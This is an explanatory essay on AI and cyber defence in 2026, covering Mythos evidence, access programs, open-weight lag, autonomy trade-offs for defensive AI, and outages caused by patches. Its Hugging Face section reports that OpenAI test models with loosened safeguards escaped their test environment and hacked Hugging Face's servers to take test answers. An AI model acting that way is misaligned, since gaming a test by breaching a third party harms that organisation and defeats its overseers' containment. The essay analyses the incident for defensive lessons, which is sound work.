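Schneier and Raghavan expect perhaps "a few years of constant hacks", after which defenders will probably come out ahead. They argue, much as Buterin does, that AI will check software as developers write it, and that a flaw removed from Firefox is gone for every attacker. Attackers would have a lasting advantage only if owners kept vulnerable equipment connected indefinitely or developers added flaws faster than AI could remove them. Both are conceivable, but Schneier and Raghavan do not expect a permanent imbalance.

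### Better models or bigger budgets

Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, partly supports him. It combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure whether a model can build a working exploit. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos or from tests too easy to show a difference.

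The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. In May, serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organizations were 262 percent above their 2025 level, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI's best example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Its false alarms were relatively rare elsewhere, partly because a model that can build an exploit can confirm that a flaw is real. This saves human reviewers time.

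If other models could already find many of the flaws, the claim that the partners needed Mythos in particular is weaker. But the case for keeping Mythos from the public is stronger, because defenders without access lost less than they feared. Anthropic mainly withheld the ability to turn a flaw into a working attack, which attackers need more than defenders do.

If money explains much of the result, security may become a spending contest. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, based this argument on the AI Security Institute's simulated attack. Each attempt by Mythos cost about $12,500, and the models kept making progress as their budgets grew. Breunig concluded that defenders must spend more on discovering exploits than attackers will spend on using them. He compared this to cryptocurrency "proof of work", where whoever does the most computation tends to win.

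The programmer antirez replied that finding bugs differs from solving a cryptocurrency puzzle. More computation will eventually solve the puzzle, but a program has a limited number of meaningful paths to explore, and a model that can't understand a flaw won't find it however often it tries. The OpenBSD flaw appears only when several harmless-looking mistakes combine. When antirez tried weaker models on it, they sometimes identified one of the mistakes but never worked out how they combined. On this view, better models and earlier access to them matter more than budgets, which supports giving defenders access first.

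The curl result is also evidence against an endless contest, since more searching found very little in code that people and machines had already examined closely, but curl is only one program. Breunig's evidence came from a network built to be broken into, and steady progress there is weak evidence of how many flaws remain in well-tested software. His best answer to the cost problem is for every company that relies on an open-source library to pay to check it. The library then gets far more scrutiny than any of them could afford alone, although attackers will also spend more on a target that so many people use.

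### Who was left out

Many defenders can't compete on spending. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gives people more time but doesn't cure anything. They note that the launch partners were among the best-equipped organizations in the software industry and did not include the hospitals, utilities and port authorities that most needed help. A hospital given a model would also need staff who can supervise it without interrupting care. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for finished tools and for engineers to install them. One American program is already spending over $40 million on automated patching for hospitals.

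Anthropic addressed part of this on 2 June by adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Independent researchers, who find many of the flaws that companies fix, had no access to Mythos at launch. In October, Anthropic opened its strongest models to qualifying security professionals through three tiers of access, which made its approach much closer to OpenAI's.

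Chinese and Russian companies remained excluded. Anthropic cites national security, and a model that writes exploits would interest a hostile government. But the Chinese firms with the most published flaws in Mosk's data are the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, and attackers use flaws in such routers to build large networks of hijacked devices. Excluding these companies also leaves out the offices that use their routers, in any country.

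## How much defensive AI should do on its own, July to December 2026

In July 2026, a group of AI models that OpenAI had been testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In August, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that every organization would need to start "significantly automating its security program" within months. The spring's access programs had mostly left open what a defensive AI may do without a person's approval.

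### The Hugging Face incident

The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse dangerous requests to measure the most they could do. They got out of the test environment, guessed that Hugging Face had the answers to the test problems, and broke into its servers to take them. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the incident, but OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, so they seem to have pursued their assigned goal much too far.

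Hugging Face's security staff and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. By the time the two companies' teams spoke, Hugging Face was already using its own open-source models to reconstruct the events.

OpenAI's main lesson was that it had to contain and monitor its models better as they improved. It also concluded that defenders should use similar models to find weaknesses, work out how attackers might combine them, and fix them "at machine speed". OpenAI's models had got into Hugging Face by combining several weaknesses, including unknown flaws and stolen passwords. If AI can do this routinely, a minor flaw that a company has put off fixing for years becomes more dangerous, and staff who fix such flaws one at a time may not finish before an attack.

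OpenAI then invited other defenders to apply for access to its models, which left it open to the charge of selling protection from a danger it had helped create. It had built the models, loosened their safeguards and failed to contain them, and Brockman admitted that the company had underestimated what they could do. But a commercial interest doesn't make the advice wrong. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases the models used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords, though OpenAI's also used previously unknown flaws.

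Brockman also wrote that competitors' tools would be good enough, and Hugging Face's defense supports this. Open-source models helped the company respond to an attack by some of the strongest models in existence, but only after the attacking models had got in. This supports automating defense, but it does little to show that defenders need the restricted models OpenAI was offering. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

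### The defender's window

The defender's window is OpenAI's term for the time before attackers can widely obtain the AI capabilities that defenders already have. Brockman argued for urgency because this window is short. OpenAI had been giving its strongest hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders, but other companies had since released open-weight models that he described as "only a few months behind the frontier".

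Independent tests broadly support him. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months on hacking tasks. It found a smaller gap in later tests, which The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts at about 4 months. AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If a lag of 4 to 10 months did apply to Mythos Preview, attackers would have had an equivalent sometime between August 2026 and February 2027.

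Four months is short for this work, because a developer who takes the usual 90 days to fix a flaw leaves users only about a month to install the patch.

Many attackers aren't waiting for better models. In early November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said AI was helping developers fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were combining existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, and that none of the weaknesses they used were new. The two statements are compatible, because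 criminals can attack more often without using the flaws AI has recently uncovered. A company with old, unpatched equipment was already exposed, and a stronger model will help it only if somebody acts on what the model finds.

On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organizations had only months to prepare, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks organizations to treat security as urgently as an ongoing incident. It recommends cheaper models for broad searches and the strongest ones for the hardest problems. It advises using other protections where a patch would interrupt an essential service. It also asks governments to pay for defenses at underfunded services and expand trusted access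 faster, and asks AI companies to provide "significant funding". It names no sums and does not discuss which actions need a person's approval.

A week later, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in subsidized access to its security models, along with training and technical help, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. The program gives priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and the maintainers of open-source software. These groups have much less money than Project Glasswing's launch partners, so the program fills a gap. A pilot with an American information-sharing center will pair the models with guided training, because a small water utility may have nobody who can tell a serious finding from a false one.

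If most of the $1 billion goes on OpenAI's own products, it is less generous than it sounds, because discounts cost the company less than the list prices suggest. Six months of access is also short for organizations that run old equipment and may need years to replace it. The dentist's office from the earlier example is not among the program's priorities, so it would have to benefit indirectly, for instance if the router's manufacturer used one of the more than 35 products and services through which OpenAI's partners offer the models.

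### What OpenAI and Anthropic leave to people

Brockman calls for automation but advises companies to introduce it in stages rather than start by building a security center that runs itself. At first, the AI should scan one codebase with read-only access or review alerts that staff have already resolved. It should summarize the evidence and recommend what to do, while a person makes every decision. As confidence grows, the company can let it comment on proposed code changes, then sort live alerts, and then close "narrowly defined false positives" by itself.

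Suppose a bank's security software raises an alarm every night because the backup program copies thousands of files. Staff have dismissed the alarm for years, so they let the AI close it. This can't cause an outage, because closing an alarm changes nothing on the live system. But it could hide a thief who copies files at the same hour, so the definition of a false alarm has to be narrow.

OpenAI itself has gone further than these first steps. AI sorts almost all of the company's security alerts before a person sees them, and OpenAI increasingly connects the alerts to "bounded automated responses", while people still make "the highest-impact decisions". Brockman doesn't say which responses are bounded or which decisions have the highest impact, and Google didn't specify this in 2024 either.

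Brockman gave AI more freedom with his own website. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check the site, and in about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, many of them probably harmless on their own. He then told the model to fix them, and over the next hour it changed security settings and moved the site to another hosting service. He approved the job as a whole and left the individual steps to the model. That is reasonable for a personal website, where the worst likely result is a few days offline.

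OpenAI's *The Defense Factory* describes how the company organized the same kind of work across its own systems. Agents keep an inventory of those systems, search them for flaws, and test each flaw in an isolated copy to see whether it is real. They then help find the team responsible and prepare a patch. People review high-impact changes and independently check that the installed fixes work.

The project grew out of an emergency effort by more than 250 staff, who resolved 53 urgent or high-priority problems on the first day. Much of the difficulty was administrative. The agents' early severity ratings were inconsistent, and OpenAI paused assigning new problems to teams until it could recognize duplicates, which made up 37 percent of the findings. After improvements, teams accepted 90.6 percent of the problems assigned to them.

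OpenAI increased the agents' workload independently of their permission to make changes. An agent that examines a thousand flaws and proposes a thousand patches is highly automated, but it can't break anything until someone installs a patch. OpenAI also lists outside companies exploring the approach. One of them, the financial company Ramp, has published an account of patching 100 vulnerabilities with "0 humans".

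Anthropic's product Claude Security also stops before installing patches. The company's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* says it scans code, checks its own findings, and writes a small patch and a test "for your team to review". Anthropic also writes that "humans decide what gets patched" in Mozilla's work on Firefox.

Both companies' products are therefore fairly close to the AI-as-a-tool approach Buterin prefers, at least for repairing code. Software teams already review each other's changes before release, so a person can check the AI's patch at the same point. An intrusion in progress has no similar point for review. If an AI detects someone copying a hospital's patient records at 3 a.m., it has to either cut the connection or wake somebody up.

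### Weighing delay against disruption

In September, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's AI gets clear feedback, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success, and defenders are changing systems they need to keep running. Martin cites two of Chismon's examples, a patch that takes down remote access and a firewall rule that stops part of a business from working. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between such a mistake and an attack.

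A simple rule can show how the two risks compare. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *D* the harm an intruder does while the AI waits for approval, and *C* the cost of shutting something down needlessly. Waiting costs *D* if the alarm is real, and acting at once costs *C* if it is false. On average, acting without approval is better when

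*p* · *D* > (1 − *p*) · *C*.

| Chance alarm is real (*p*) | Harm while waiting (*D*) | Cost of needless shutdown (*C*) | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 500 | 90 | 50 | Act |
| 0.9 | 100 | 2,000 | 90 | 200 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 900 | 200 | Act |
| 0.09 | 100 | 500 | 9 | 455 | Ask |

OpenAI argues for automation mainly on the basis of *D*. If attackers work faster, they do more damage during the same ten-minute wait for approval, which moves the situation from the second row of the table to the third. Chismon objects that *C* can be very large and that defenders often can't tell whether an action worked.

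The last row is more realistic than it may look. A detector might catch 99 percent of attacks and raise a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless events. If one event in 1,000 is an attack, about 9 percent of its alarms are real, because harmless events are so much more common. A company that mistakes the detector's 99 percent for *p* would shut down its own systems far too often. An attacker might also set off false alarms on purpose so that the defending AI causes the outage.

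Companies can also change *C*. Disconnecting one laptop for ten minutes does little harm even if the alarm is false, while disconnecting a hospital's records system could harm patients. The NCSC suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and most of these affect *C*. A company could use them to approve some kinds of action in advance and require a call to the person on duty before taking others.

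The rule makes human approval look better than it is, because it assumes that the person who answers will decide correctly. Someone who approves 200 requests in a night probably slows decisions more than they improve them. The rule also leaves out the burden of waking that person.

Chismon and Brockman agree about where to start. Chismon recommends low-risk uses such as having AI summarize threat reports for human analysts, which resembles Brockman's first stage. They disagree more about timing. Brockman wants organizations to automate a great deal within months, while Chismon considers safe autonomous action an unsolved problem and tells organizations not to wait for it before improving their security in ordinary ways. His agency is nevertheless building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

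### How fast an AI attack is

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest simulated company network. AISI built the network with a security firm over five months, followed many recommended practices, and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over without human help in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. In April, each of Mythos Preview's attempts at a much easier network cost about $12,500.

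The result is strong evidence that defenders can't rely on careful network design alone to stop a model like this. It is much weaker evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, a setup error gave the model more initial access than intended, and nobody was defending the network. No defender had used the same model beforehand to search the network and then closed the routes it found. A second round of attacks after such repairs would be more informative because it would show whether the model could still find ways in.

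The low price helps both sides. A company with approved access to a model without the usual safeguards could run a similar attack on itself every week for less than $9,000 a year. Fixing the weaknesses would then cost more than finding them. The difference between the models supports OpenAI's belief that a short lead can be valuable, because a defender with GPT-6.2 Astra could find routes that an attacker with GPT-5.6 Sol would probably miss.

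The test is weaker evidence for letting AI act without approval. Even the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A person could have taken ten minutes to consider an alarm early in the attack and still had plenty of time, but ten minutes might have been too long if the alarm had gone off only near the end. Small organizations often have nobody on duty at night, so their choice may be between an automatic response and no response until morning.

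### When the repair causes the outage

A series of outages in November showed how disruptive a defensive mistake can be. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The government and several of the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer.

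Only the NSA's outage has a reported link to flaws that AI found. In October, after AI helped uncover serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, the NSA told organizations to patch at once or go offline. In November, an internal NSA network for classified information went down during what the agency called routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the failure to the PHP patches, after which some systems did "not come back up".

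In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) explains why such accidents may become more common. Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, used to let patches "bake in", waiting to see whether they broke anything at other organizations. He thinks companies no longer have time for this. Attackers were using the PHP flaws within days, and Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November alone. Attackers also use AI to work out which flaw a new patch fixes, according to a Google report that Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite, so companies may then have to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw.

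In the exposure model, installing patches faster closes more flaws in time, but the model leaves out the damage from faulty patches. In the 2025 contests between AI agents, the defending agents often broke a service while fixing a flaw in it. Goldstein says a person who understands the system should approve whatever goes into production. That would catch some errors, but human control did not prevent Microsoft's outage, in which the company said AI agents had played no part. A company can limit the damage by installing a patch on a few machines first, watching them for an hour, and keeping a quick way to undo the change. An AI could do most of this without approval, because a mistake on a few machines does much less damage than one on all of them.
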